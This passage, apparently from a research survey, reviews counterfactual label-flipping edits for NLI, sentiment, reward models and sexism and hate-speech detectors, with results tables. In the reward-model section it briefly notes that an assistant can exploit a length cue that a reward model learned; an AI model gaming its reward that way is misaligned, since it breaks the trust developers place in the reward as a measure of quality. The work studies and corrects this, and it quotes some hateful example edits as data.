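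Edits also help less when a model is better pretrained. In Joshi and He's tests on MNLI, edits raised BERT's accuracy by less than the variation between training runs, but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. Larger pretrained models learn better from the few examples in ordinary data that contradict a cue. In terms of the linear model, RoBERTa started with less weight on spurious features, so edits had less to correct, but they could still reduce its weight on useful features that nobody had edited.

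### How edits create new cues

The words that editors add or remove do not balance out across the two labels, and if many editors use the same word, they can create a new cue or strengthen an existing one.

Suppose "not" occurs in 20 hypotheses in a small dataset, 12 of them contradictions. Workers then turn 100 entailments into contradictions and insert "not" in 40 of them. The word now occurs in 60 hypotheses, 52 of them contradictions, so the share of hypotheses with "not" that are contradictions has grown from 60% to 87%.

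Joshi and He found this pattern in the real data. Contradictions were already the largest group among SNLI hypotheses with "no", "not" or "n't", and adding the edits increased their share. To measure the effect on models, they used two test sets in which relying on negation leads to the wrong answer. One was the Negation stress test, which Huang and colleagues had also used and which adds the phrase "and false is not true". The other consisted of ordinary MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions.

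| Training data | Stress test | Ordinary MNLI pairs with negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 57.5 | 63.3 |
| With edits | 49.6 | 55.7 |

The second column matters because an artificial test can exaggerate a weakness. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) demonstrate this in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* with models' tendency to answer "entailment" when a hypothesis repeats the premise's words. On pairs where that answer is wrong, a large RoBERTa model scored 56.2% on HANS, a specially written test set, but 93.6% on similar pairs from MNLI. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so some of the model's errors on HANS have nothing to do with word overlap. For negation, the loss was nearly eight points on both kinds of test, so the odd phrase in the stress test cannot fully explain it.

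Edits also increased the share of entailments among SNLI pairs with high word overlap. It is harder to tell whether this hurt the models, because those trained with and without edits both scored below 10% on the HANS pairs that are not entailments, and Qiu and colleagues' models improved on a different overlap test after training on edits.

Negation is difficult because it fits neither group of features in the linear model. Joshi and colleagues describe features with two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the feature in a text that contains it changes the label. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text produces the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. "Not" scores high on necessity, since removing it from "The differential will not grow" can remove a contradiction, but low on sufficiency,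 since many sentences with "not" don't contradict anything.

A model should ignore the director's name, but it should use "not" together with the rest of the sentence. For a feature like "not", Joshi and colleagues report that balancing the data did not make models equally accurate with and without the feature, and that deleting it from a model's internal representation clearly lowered accuracy. Training data should therefore show "not" in many contexts with different labels. Workers who insert it mostly to create contradictions instead link it to one label.

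### When do edits remove single-word cues?

*Competency Problems*, the paper whose stricter definition treats every correlation between a word and a label as spurious, works out a condition under which editing removes such correlations. It starts from balanced data with two labels, in which each word is equally common with both. A biased collector then throws away a fraction r of the examples that combine a given word with a given label, such as "amazing" with "negative". Among the remaining texts with "amazing", the share of positive ones is:

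P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is one half, two thirds of the texts with "amazing" are positive. Collecting more data in the same way does not help, because the expected share does not depend on dataset size.

Now suppose that editors change these texts but leave "amazing" in place, and that the label flips in a fraction s of the edited texts with the word. In the edited texts, the share becomes:

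P(positive | "amazing") = (1 − rs) / (2 − r)

With r at one half, the share is 67% if no labels flip, 50% if half of them do, and 33% if all of them do. The edited texts alone are therefore balanced when editors flip half of the labels. If editors flip every label, "amazing" becomes a sign of a negative review in the edited texts. Counterfactually augmented data avoids this problem because it also includes the originals, and the average of 67% and 33% is 50%.

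The edits Gardner and colleagues made for their contrast sets followed this pattern. For BoolQ, the median word had a flip rate of 43%. Nearly all words in the edited questions were close to balanced, although many in the originals were not. Editors of IMDb reviews flipped every label, and the edited reviews had about as many skewed words as the originals.

The proof requires strong assumptions, including that the choice of which words to edit is unrelated to whether the label changes. Workers violate this assumption whenever they insert "no" to make a contradiction, and *Competency Problems* warns that large edited datasets are therefore unlikely to be free of cues. It recommends checking word counts during editing.

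Balancing the words also doesn't guarantee better accuracy. Many of the crowd-written BoolQ edits kept the answer, roughly in line with the condition, but Khashabi and colleagues found that an edited question helped only about as much as a new one.

### Is it worth balancing every word?

The reason to try is that small imbalances affect models too. *Competency Problems* gave a model trained on SNLI single words as its only input. For each label, the researchers compared the 50 words with the strongest statistical link to it and the 50 with the weakest. The model gave the label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability after the strongly linked words, which included common ones such as "for" and "near". However, one-word inputs are unnatural, and the model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

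Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that balancing single words is both too little and, if taken further, too much. They give a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Label |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word is a cue. But a model can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and then get "not very good" wrong. Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well. In this example, that would mean adding "very good" and "not bad", both with negative labels, and a model could then learn nothing from the data. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text leaves no information about the labels. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of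 balancing removes all the spurious cues and keeps enough to learn from.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that such data would be desirable. Writers leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with what is usually true, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. A model that had learned no such defaults would fail to understand text that left anything unstated. Whether this part of the objection applies depends on the model's purpose. A default about gifts is harmless in a review classifier, but the default that comments containing "gay" are toxic is the error that balancing was meant to correct. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing can remove some cues and improve accuracy on new data.

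Eisenstein shows how unnatural fully balanced language would be. In his example, reviewers give praise either directly ("was great") or by denying a fault ("wasn't disappointing"), and complain either directly ("was disappointing") or by denying a merit ("wasn't great"). Reviewers would have to use the indirect form exactly half the time for neither "great" nor "wasn't" to carry any information about whether a review is positive. If they use it 10% of the time, 90% of the reviews with "great" are positive, even when the data are collected properly.

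Eisenstein compares this with a dataset in which reviewers happen to like pizza. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with praise, but only changing "amazing" can reverse the verdict. Other reviewers may well dislike pizza, but few will use "amazing" as a complaint. He therefore recommends removing only correlations like the one between "pizza" and praise.

Editors who flip labels follow this advice only in part. To reverse the review, an editor will change "amazing" and keep "pizza", but editors also keep words that matter, like "two" in Joshi and He's example.

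## Can machine-written edits supply the variety that crowd workers did not?

Language models can write more varied edits than crowd workers did, and in sentiment analysis these edits raised out-of-distribution accuracy by roughly as much as human ones. But in the most convincing comparisons with equal amounts of ordinary data, the gain was a point or less. Adding more machine-written text often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy, so quantity does not explain the gain.

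### Where automatic editing goes wrong

Crowd workers who keep making the same few changes limit what a model can learn, so several teams replaced them with language models. Their methods are similar. A program chooses which part of a text to change or which words to keep, and a language model writes a new version. Another model then estimates whether the label has flipped, though some methods skip this check. The program discards edits that fail and adds the rest to the training data with the new label.

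The program may change a word that does not determine the label. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a reviewer who "unfortunately" had to rent a games console to play a game but couldn't wait to buy it. An older method replaced "unfortunately" with "fortunately" and relabelled the review as negative, although it was still positive.

The language model may also repeat the tricks that crowd workers used. In an example from *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022), GPT-3 contradicted "My taxes are $135" with "My taxes are not $135", which strengthens the link between negation and contradiction. The model may also change too much. One edit turned a review that began "Long, boring, blasphemous" into "Back in the days, this movie was brought to perfection." Almost nothing of the original remains, so the pair works like two unrelated reviews and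 does very little to cancel out spurious cues.

Machine-written edits often have the wrong label. Dixit and colleagues checked a sample of their edits and found wrong labels on 41% of the film reviews and 40% of the NLI pairs. Howard and colleagues checked 50 edits from their main method, and only about half had changed the sentiment. A strict filter removes many such errors, but it may also remove valid edits that the checking model misclassifies.

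### Borrowing words from other texts

CORE gives the language model new words to use. Dixit and colleagues trained a search system on the 1,700 IMDb reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' workers had edited. The system represents each text as a list of numbers, and training moves a review's list closer to that of its human edit and away from those of its paraphrases. The system thus learns to find passages that resemble a review but express the opposite opinion.

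CORE searched about 8 million sentences from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon film reviews, and a program reduced the retrieved passages to keywords. GPT-3 then edited the review using these keywords, two worked examples and instructions like those given to the crowd workers. CORE therefore still needs some human edits to begin with.

The team added 1,700 of the new edits to the full IMDb training set and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT. It also tried adding the same number of other texts. The table gives accuracies on Twitter messages, SST-2 (short extracts from film reviews) and Yelp.

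| Added to the IMDb reviews | Twitter | SST-2 | Yelp | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| Ordinary Amazon film reviews | 69.7 | 73.2 | 84.5 | 75.8 |
| Human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 85.1 |
| GPT-3 edits without retrieved words | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 85.5 |
| CORE edits | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 87.0 |

CORE beat human edits by 1.9 points on average and the model without additions by 3.7. It beat the size-matched baseline by 11.2 points, but this figure probably exaggerates its advantage. The Amazon reviews added for that baseline enlarged the training set by only about 7%, yet accuracy on SST-2 fell by 11.5 points, far more than a few more genuine film reviews would be expected to cause. The model without additions is the better baseline, because 7% more data should change little.

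A smaller experiment had a more plausible baseline. Each model trained on 6,000 examples, either all from SST-2 or 4,000 from SST-2 and 2,000 edits. Average accuracy on Twitter, Yelp and IMDb was 80.9% without edits, 81.3% with CORE edits and 80.8% with edits from Polyjuice, a generator that makes a requested type of change, such as a negation. The edits helped more on IMDb contrast sets, where accuracy rose from 78.3% to 80.2% with CORE and to 84.7% with Polyjuice, whose edits people had labelled.

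CORE's advantage over ordinary data was also small in NLI. The team added to MNLI either about 9,500 CORE edits or about the same number of pairs from WaNLI, a dataset that GPT-3 wrote and people labelled. Across nine outside tests, accuracy averaged 57.1% with CORE, 56.9% with WaNLI and 56.0% with MNLI alone.

### How close should an edit stay to the original?

Howard and colleagues deliberately allowed larger changes. Their program links the words of a film-review sentence to ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, which picks out mostly nouns, such as "movie" and "plot devices". A version of GPT-2 fine-tuned only on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new sentence, and a search procedure looks for the sentence y with the highest score:

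score(y) = p(y | x) − λ × (number of missing concepts)

Here x is the opening of the original sentence, p is the probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to the new sentence, and λ is a large penalty. The penalty keeps the subject the same while the model changes the opinion. In the main version, x is the longest neutral opening, so the new sentence differs from the original only from the point where the opinion begins.

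The next table compares RoBERTa models that each trained on 8,173 sentences. In every row but the first, 2,203 of these were edits. The figures are averages over 30 training runs.

| Training sentences | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 | 87.7 |
| With automatic antonym swaps | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 87.6 |
| With NeuroCounterfactuals | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 88.5 |
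| With human edits | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 |

NeuroCounterfactuals gained 0.8 points over the size-matched baseline, and human edits gained 1.2. The human edits' lead came entirely from Twitter. Howard and colleagues also compared closer and looser versions of their own edits, and the closer ones did better on Twitter and Amazon and about equally well on Yelp. Removing the required concepts lowered accuracy on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews.

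The team concludes that the best edits are neither minimal nor unconstrained. The evidence against unconstrained edits is good, but the evidence against minimal ones is weaker, because the crowd workers' minimal edits did at least as well on average. The automatic antonym swaps may have failed because they were clumsy rather than because they were small.

### Large numbers of edits with a strict filter

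*DISCO* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2022) generates many candidate edits and discards the doubtful ones. A program divides an SNLI premise into phrases and blanks out one phrase at a time. GPT-3 fills each blank with text meant to give the premise and hypothesis a chosen new label. Simple rules then remove edits that copy the prompt, repeat too much of the hypothesis or use common negation words to flip the label.

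A strong NLI model, the teacher, then measures how much the edit raises the probability of the new label:

shift = p(new label | edited premise, hypothesis) − p(new label | original premise, hypothesis)

The program keeps edits with a large shift. In a sample of 510, human annotators gave 83.1% of DISCO's edits the intended label, compared with 82.6% of the crowd workers' edits. Since workers had already checked the human edits, some of the annotators' disagreements with the intended labels probably reflect unclear cases rather than mistakes. DISCO was weaker at creating contradictions, where annotators confirmed 76% to 79% of its labels, compared with 86% of the human ones.

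Chen and colleagues trained a large RoBERTa model on several datasets and tested it on the harder parts of MNLI and on QNLI, which adapts a question-answering dataset to NLI.

| Training data | Examples | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random SNLI pairs | 100,000 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 73.4 |
| Random pairs and human edits | 108,330 | 79.0 | 79.0 | 72.8 |
| Random pairs and DISCO | 165,418 | 80.5 | 80.2 | 77.7 |
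| DISCO only | 75,000 | 79.2 | 79.5 | 79.1 |
| All of SNLI | 549,367 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 64.5 |

Models trained with added DISCO data scored an average of 2.5 points higher than those trained with added human edits, but they also received about eight times as many added examples. No baseline matches the DISCO data exactly in size, so the fairest comparison is between DISCO alone and the larger set of random pairs. DISCO led by 1.2 and 0.4 points on MNLI and by 5.7 on QNLI.

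Even this lead may not come from the edits. DISCO started from SNLI pairs that an earlier procedure had selected as ambiguous, which may be more useful for training than random ones. The teacher was also among the best NLI models of its time, and training the smaller model on edits filtered by the teacher may transfer some of the teacher's ability.

### A hundred human labels

People can label a few edits and let a classifier label the rest. *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (Balashankar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used 1,000 Polyjuice edits of SST-2 sentences, 100 of them labelled by people. The labelling classifier receives the original sentence, its label, the edit, and the ordinary sentiment classifier's predictions for both sentences. Given that "This movie is full of grace" is positive, for instance, it only has to judge what changes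 when "mistakes" replaces "grace". In the full method, the generator favours edits that the labelling classifier is uncertain about.

The table shows error rates, so lower is better. Each of the last three rows uses 1,000 edits.

| Training | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 15.2 |
| Edits labelled by the sentiment classifier | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 | 15.5 |
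| Edits labelled by the pairwise classifier | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 | 13.6 |
| Full method | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 | 11.9 |

The abstract reports 14% to 21% fewer errors on six outside datasets, two of which consist of edited film reviews, but the error rates in the results imply reductions of about 22% to 36%. The study had no baseline with 1,000 additional ordinary sentences, so it does not show that edits were better than more data. Labelling did matter, because edits labelled by the sentiment classifier itself brought no benefit. Choosing the edits more carefully reduced errors further on three of four datasets.

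### Variety or quantity?

Adding more edits of the same kind did little to improve accuracy on text from other sources. Howard and colleagues also kept all 8,173 original sentences and added 4,732 edits instead of 2,203, but average accuracy on Twitter, Yelp and Amazon stayed at 88.5%. With 7,489 edits, accuracy continued to rise on IMDb contrast sets but levelled off on Amazon reviews. The full SNLI dataset was seven times as large as DISCO's but produced a less accurate model on all three outside tests.

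CORE provides the best evidence for variety, because Dixit and colleagues could remove the retrieved words without changing the editor or the number of edits. In NLI, retrieval lowered the share of edits that used negation from about 15% to 7%. On HANS, which tests reliance on word overlap, accuracy was 68.2% without edits, 64.4% with the more repetitive plain GPT-3 edits and 72.6% with the more varied CORE edits.

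Replacing the trained search system with an ordinary keyword search lowered accuracy on HANS to 60.5%. Retrieving new words seems to help only if the words suggest a relevant way to change the label.

Balashankar and colleagues left out one type of edit at a time. Removing a type from all the training data raised errors on that type by 3 to 12 percentage points, but removing it only from the labelling classifier's training data barely changed them. The final model therefore needed training on many types of edit, but people did not need to label examples of each. These tests used edited sentences, so they do not establish how much variety helps on natural text.

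I think the useful kind of variety is in how edits change the label, and varied wording is only a rough sign of it. Chen and colleagues report self-BLEU scores of 0.23 for DISCO and 0.79 for human edits, where lower means more varied. Dixit and colleagues report 0.45 for CORE and 0.76 for human edits, but they compare each edit with its original, which measures how much an edit changes rather than how much edits differ from one another. Measured by distinct word pairs, NeuroCounterfactuals were slightly less varied than human edits, and the unhelpful antonym swaps were the most varied.

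### Changing the cue and keeping the label

When developers know which cue is spurious, a language model can change the cue instead of the label. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, compare this approach with reweighting, which gives more weight to training examples that go against the spurious association:

weight = P(label) × P(cue) / P(label, cue)

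Suppose two doctors wrote 1,000 patient notes, half of them about sick patients. One doctor wrote 90% of the notes about sick patients, and the other wrote 90% of those about healthy patients. Reweighting gives the 900 notes that fit this pattern a weight of 0.56 and the 100 exceptions a weight of 5. The exceptions then carry half of the total weight, so an average over the weighted notes is only about as reliable as one over 360 equally weighted notes. If the doctors' shares were 99% instead of 90%, it would be only about as reliable as an average over 40.

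Augmentation avoids this loss by producing a version of every note in the other doctor's style, with the diagnosis unchanged. Each style then appears equally often with each diagnosis. Feder and colleagues derive upper limits on how far a classifier's error on such balanced data can exceed its training error:

- reweighting: √(2d · log(1/δ) / N) + d′ · log(1/δ) / N
- augmentation: √(log(1/δ) / N) + D + λ

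N is the number of original examples, and δ is the permitted chance that the limit fails. The quantities d and d′ grow with the association between label and cue. D is the average distance between the generated texts and the texts that the other doctors would have written. λ is a further penalty for imperfect generation, and it falls to zero as the texts become accurate.

Augmentation should therefore need fewer examples when the spurious association is strong and the generated texts are realistic. With unlimited data, the upper limit on reweighting's error shrinks to zero, while errors in the generated texts remain. The argument compares upper limits rather than actual errors, but simulations supported it: reweighting did better only when the generated examples were badly distorted.

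Feder and colleagues also tested the approach on restaurant reviews selected so that mentioning food correlated with the rating. A model trained on the original reviews was 64% accurate when this correlation changed. Reweighting raised accuracy to 68%, and targeted rewriting raised it to 75%. Simply asking a language model for more reviews lowered accuracy from 64% to 62%, which is further evidence that more machine-written text is not enough.

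### Edited answers for reward models

Developers of chat assistants often train a reward model to score answers, then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The reward model learns from pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. If the preferred answers tend to be longer, the model may reward length itself, a spurious cue that the assistant can exploit.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use label-flipping edits to reduce this problem. Their method, Crome, asks a language model which qualities matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. The language model then rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one of these respects. The original and its rewrite form a training pair, and the better version gets the preference label. A standard reward model converts the scores s of two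 answers into a probability:

P(A is better than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters, so features that the rewrite leaves unchanged largely cancel out, as "horror" does in an edited film review. Rewriting can still create new cues, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore also trains the reward model on each pair of answers matched with an unrelated question. Since neither answers that question, the pair is labeled a tie, with a target probability of 0.5, so the longer answer earns no credit for its length.

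The method depends on the language model's list of the qualities that matter, although the developers do not have to list the spurious cues. If the model omits a quality, the edits will leave that quality unchanged, just as a crowd worker who changed "eating" left the number of children alone. The original preference pairs remain in the training data and may limit the damage.

Crome raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers, by up to 5.4 percentage points over standard baselines. The largest gains were 13.2 points in safety and 7.2 in reasoning. Crome keeps only the generated pairs that a baseline reward model gets wrong or finds uncertain, so the new data are harder than average. A gain over a model trained only on the original preferences could therefore come from the edits, the additional pairs or the selection of difficult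 ones. Separating these explanations would require a baseline trained on the same number of pairs, with ordinary pairs as difficult as the generated ones.

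## What happened when label-flipping edits were used to detect sexism and hate speech?

Label-flipping edits made detectors of sexism and hate speech more accurate on posts from new sources, but usually also made them flag more harmless posts that mention women or minorities. This side effect tended to be worst when the edits changed the gendered word or the name of the group.

Of the classifier tasks, detecting sexism and hate speech is the most similar to deciding when to refuse a request, because both involve identifying harm, and the words that accompany harm also occur in harmless text. A slur can appear in an insult, in the target's report of the insult and in a reply that condemns it, much as "kill" appears in questions about people and about Python processes. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) attributes the wrongful removal of such replies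 to classifiers that confuse using a word with mentioning it. The paper adds that people can also disguise harassment as a reply, so allowing every quotation would let some abuse through.

### Accuracy on new sources

Sen, Samory and colleagues (*How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, 2021) trained BERT and logistic regression, a simpler classifier that stores one weight per word. The sexism data contained 2,854 original texts and 912 edits by crowd workers, who only turned sexist texts into harmless ones. The hate speech data contained 12,291 originals and 10,948 edits by expert annotators, who turned hateful texts into harmless ones and harmless texts into hateful ones.

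The edits replaced original examples instead of adding to them, so the baselines had training sets of the same size. Edits made up half of the training data for hate speech and a quarter for sexism. The outside test sets were 3,436 posts from a contest on detecting sexism and 3,000 tweets from a contest on detecting hate speech against immigrants and women.

The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. A label's F1 score combines precision (what share of the texts given that label should have it) with recall (what share of the texts that should have it are given it). Each cell lists the result without edits first, then with edits.

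| Task and model | Same source as training | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Sexism, BERT | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.56 / 0.66 |
| Sexism, logistic regression | 0.79 / 0.72 | 0.50 / 0.55 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.63 / 0.66 |
| Hate speech, logistic regression | 0.92 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.57 |

Every model became less accurate on data from the source it was trained on and more accurate on data from the new source. BERT gained ten points on sexism, far more than the two it gained in the same study's sentiment experiment.

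### How a gendered word becomes the label

Sen and colleagues sorted the edits by the words they changed. A construct-driven edit changes the words that define what the classifier should detect. The researchers took these to be gendered words for sexism and identity terms for hate speech. A construct-agnostic edit makes some other change, such as adding a negation.

| Kind of edit | Original | Edited |
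|---|---|---|
| Construct-driven | "Females should not commentate on sport" | "AI should not commentate on sport" |
| Construct-agnostic | "[identity] stink" | "awful graffitti I saw today: '[identity] stink'" |

The second edit turns abuse into a report of abuse and keeps the identity term. Such edits were rare for sexism, where 79% of the edits changed a gendered word. For hate speech, 23% changed an identity term and 55% changed a word that expresses feeling. These shares are approximate because the edits were classified using word lists. In a check of 100 edits from all the tasks, the lists classified 89 correctly, and the graffiti edit was among their mistakes.

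In a classifier that adds up word weights, the words shared by the two sentences about sport cancel out, as "horror" does in an edited film review:

score(original) − score(edited) = w("females") − w("AI")

The classifier can only separate the two sentences by giving "females" a higher weight than "AI", so it doesn't learn from the pair that "should not" matters. In film reviews this was harmless, since the words that workers changed, such as "fascinating", express the opinion itself. "Females" only names the target. Like "not" in a contradiction, it is often necessary for the label but rarely sufficient, because a sentence also has to demean the target to be sexist.

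One-sided edits also skew the word counts. Suppose "women" occurs in 120 sexist and 60 harmless training texts, so 67% of the texts with the word are sexist. Replacing half of the harmless texts with edits that lack the word would leave about 30 harmless texts with "women" and raise the share to 80%. Term balancing lowers this share instead.

The weights in the logistic regression moved as this account predicts. After training with edits, the weight of "women" as a sign of sexism rose from 3.67 to 6.08 and that of "woman" from 2.39 to 4.31. "People" became a stronger sign of a harmless text, and "adults" and "person" joined it among the strongest such signs, presumably because workers had substituted them for gendered words. The weight of "football" fell from 2.98 to 1.25, as the designers of the edits intended. Part of the change may have another cause, because only the model trained with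 edits ignored common words such as "should".

The change was starker in the two hate speech models, which had identical settings. With edits, "Black" went from a sign of harmless text (−2.76) to a sign of hate (2.29). Without edits, the strongest sign of hate was "love" (11.32), probably because annotators had written many of the originals to fool an earlier classifier. With edits, "love" dropped out of the top 20, and most of the list became slurs and names of groups, which were already a familiar cue.

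### False positives on harmless posts

To find out whether this harmed innocent posts, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) kept only the outside posts that contain gendered words (2,224 posts) or identity terms (1,490) in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*. They also used HateCheck, a collection of 3,728 short test cases that includes many harmless uses of identity terms. For the sexism models, they used only its 509 cases about women.

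The table gives percentages, first without edits and then with them. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of harmful texts that the model caught minus the share of harmless texts that it flagged. A model that flags at random scores zero.

| Test and model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed | Caught minus wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, outside posts, BERT | 16 / 37 | 64 / 33 | 20 / 30 |
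| Sexism, outside posts, logistic regression | 19 / 29 | 71 / 56 | 10 / 15 |
| Hate speech, outside posts, BERT | 36 / 43 | 44 / 24 | 20 / 33 |
| Hate speech, outside posts, logistic regression | 12 / 31 | 93 / 53 | −5 / 16 |
| Sexism, HateCheck, BERT | 32 / 49 | 57 / 41 | 11 / 10 |
| Sexism, HateCheck, logistic regression | 32 / 60 | 65 / 32 | 3 / 8 |
| Hate speech, HateCheck, BERT | 24 / 8 | 35 / 13 | 41 / 79 |
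| Hate speech, HateCheck, logistic regression | 45 / 50 | 47 / 28 | 8 / 22 |

The false positive rate rose in seven of the eight comparisons, and it more than doubled for BERT on the outside posts about sexism. The models trained with edits missed less abuse in all eight, which is why their macro F1 was higher. A model can produce this pattern by flagging more of everything, and that seems to be all that happened to BERT on the HateCheck cases about women. In the other comparisons the last column went up, so those models also got better at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. A stricter cut-off might have kept some of the benefit without the extra false positives, but Sen and colleagues measured each model at a single cut-off. The training data for the sexism models with edits was also half sexist, compared with 44% of the original data, and this alone could have made them flag more.

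Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common abuse is. For BERT on the outside posts, edits lowered the share of sexist posts missed by 31 points and raised the share of harmless posts flagged by 21. If a fraction π of the posts is sexist, the total number of errors falls only when:

31π > 21(1 − π), or π > 0.40

The edits looked good by macro F1 because just over half of the test posts were sexist. If only 100 out of 1,000 posts were sexist, the model with edits would catch 67 of them instead of 36, but it would also wrongly flag 333 other posts instead of 144. These errors often affect the people the classifier should protect, since members of minorities use identity terms to describe themselves and to report abuse.

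The exception in the table is BERT on HateCheck's hate speech cases, where training with edits cut the false positive rate from 24% to 8%. The model trained without edits had flagged sentences like "I absolutely adore Muslims". Sen and colleagues credit the many edits that changed emotion words, and the very large weight on "love" in the simpler model supports this explanation. Much of the improvement probably came from correcting a quirk of the original data, so a developer with more typical data would likely see a smaller one.

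### Mixing the two kinds of edit

Sen and colleagues then trained models on data that was 20% edits. These edits were all construct-driven, all construct-agnostic, or half of each. The table shows false positive rates, in percent, on held-out texts that came from the same source as the training data and contained gendered words or identity terms.

| Edits in training | Sexism, BERT | Sexism, logistic regression | Hate speech, BERT | Hate speech, logistic regression |
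|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 24 | 0 | 10 |
| Construct-driven | 29 | 35 | 8 | 15 |
| Construct-agnostic | 27 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Half of each | 25 | 25 | 2 | 12 |

Construct-driven edits produced the most false positives in every column. The even mixture lowered that rate by 4 and 10 points for sexism and by 6 and 3 points for hate speech, but never below the rate without edits. The hate speech figures come from only 40 harmless texts, so BERT's drop from 8% to 2% means one error instead of three. The sexism figures are more reliable because they come from 385 harmless texts.

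On HateCheck, construct-driven edits again gave BERT the highest false positive rate for both tasks. For hate speech, using the mixture instead lowered that rate without lowering F1. The ranking was less clear on the outside posts. In the 2021 experiments, which measured only F1, construct-driven edits had done best for sexism and a mixture had done best for hate speech. A developer who chose sexism edits by F1 alone would therefore have picked the kind that made the model most likely to flag harmless posts.

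When edits of all kinds made up 25% of the sexism data, BERT flagged 41% of the same harmless texts, far more than in any run with 20% edited data. Five extra percentage points can hardly explain such a jump, so the balance of labels or the choice of examples probably mattered as well as the kind of edit.

### Edits by language models

A language model could in principle supply the missing variety. In *People Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared the human edits with edits by Polyjuice, Flan-T5 (an open language model) and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They trained RoBERTa on the same amount of data each time and tested it on HateCheck, three outside datasets for sexism and four for hate speech.

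Human edits gave the best average for hate speech, and a mixture of human and machine edits gave the best for sexism. ChatGPT's edits came close to the human ones, while those of Polyjuice and Flan-T5 did poorly, mainly because of wrong labels. Two of the researchers read 100 edits from each program for each task and judged that 57% of the sexism edits and 70% of the hate speech edits had not flipped the label. Flan-T5, for instance, changed "Men are more willing to take risks than women" to "less willing", which is just as sexist. ChatGPT failed less often, in 14% of sexism edits and 42% of hate speech edits, but it rewrote much more, changing about 12 words on average in its sexism edits, compared with 2 or 3 for the crowd workers.

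ChatGPT sometimes failed because it refused to make a harmless text hateful. The researchers tried to filter out these refusals, but some entered the training data labeled "hateful". A classifier trained on them learns to treat polite statements about respect as hate speech.

To see which edits a model learns most easily, Sen and colleagues measured how much a text helps the model predict its label:

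PVI = log₂ p(label | text) − log₂ p(label | no text)

A negative pointwise V-information (PVI) value often means that the label is wrong. ChatGPT's change of "My neighbour is from africa" to "My neighbor is a filthy African" was among the easiest hate speech examples. Hateful edits that added an identity term had PVI scores about 0.10 higher than other hateful edits, after the researchers controlled for the length and source of the edit. Sen and colleagues warn that such edits tie identity terms more closely to hate and could increase false positives. ChatGPT's hate speech edits were easier to learn than the human ones, but classifiers trained on them were less accurate.

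ChatGPT cost only $162.22 in total for three edits of each of about 13,500 texts and labels for about 102,000 test texts. With error rates like these, most of the expense would be paying people to check the labels. ChatGPT often labelled the test texts better than the trained classifiers did, but it did badly on a sexism dataset released after its launch, so the older test sets may have been in its training data.

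Later work has applied the idea to other languages and media. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that some kinds of counterfactual data made a Dutch version of BERT treat groups more equally, but data written by a language model did not, especially for toxic texts, possibly because the examples were unrealistic. Accuracy also rose, though the training sets differed in size, so part of that gain may have come from extra data.

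*Labels or Input?* (2025) rewrites hateful memes as harmless ones and reports a higher F1 score. The sexism edits ran in the same direction and raised false positives along with F1, so a higher F1 does not show that the classifier wrongly flags fewer harmless memes about minorities.

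## What do contrast sets reveal about a model, and what can they not show?

A contrast set can show that a model ignores a detail that determines the correct label, but not that it would respond to other details. A high score may also come from familiarity with how the test works. Language models tested in 2026 rarely failed on simple logical pairs, but on pairs of scientific tables and figures, the best of them failed about a quarter of the time when they judged each item alone.

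### Gaps in the test data

Gardner and colleagues picture texts as points on a plane, with a winding line between the points of one label and those of another. Annotators' habits leave parts of the plane empty, and a much simpler line can then separate the remaining points. That line also does well on the test set, which has the same gaps. Nobody can fill every gap, so the team adds points close to individual test items and checks whether the model labels them correctly. It defines the neighbourhood of a test item x as follows:

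local decision boundary of x = { (x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε }

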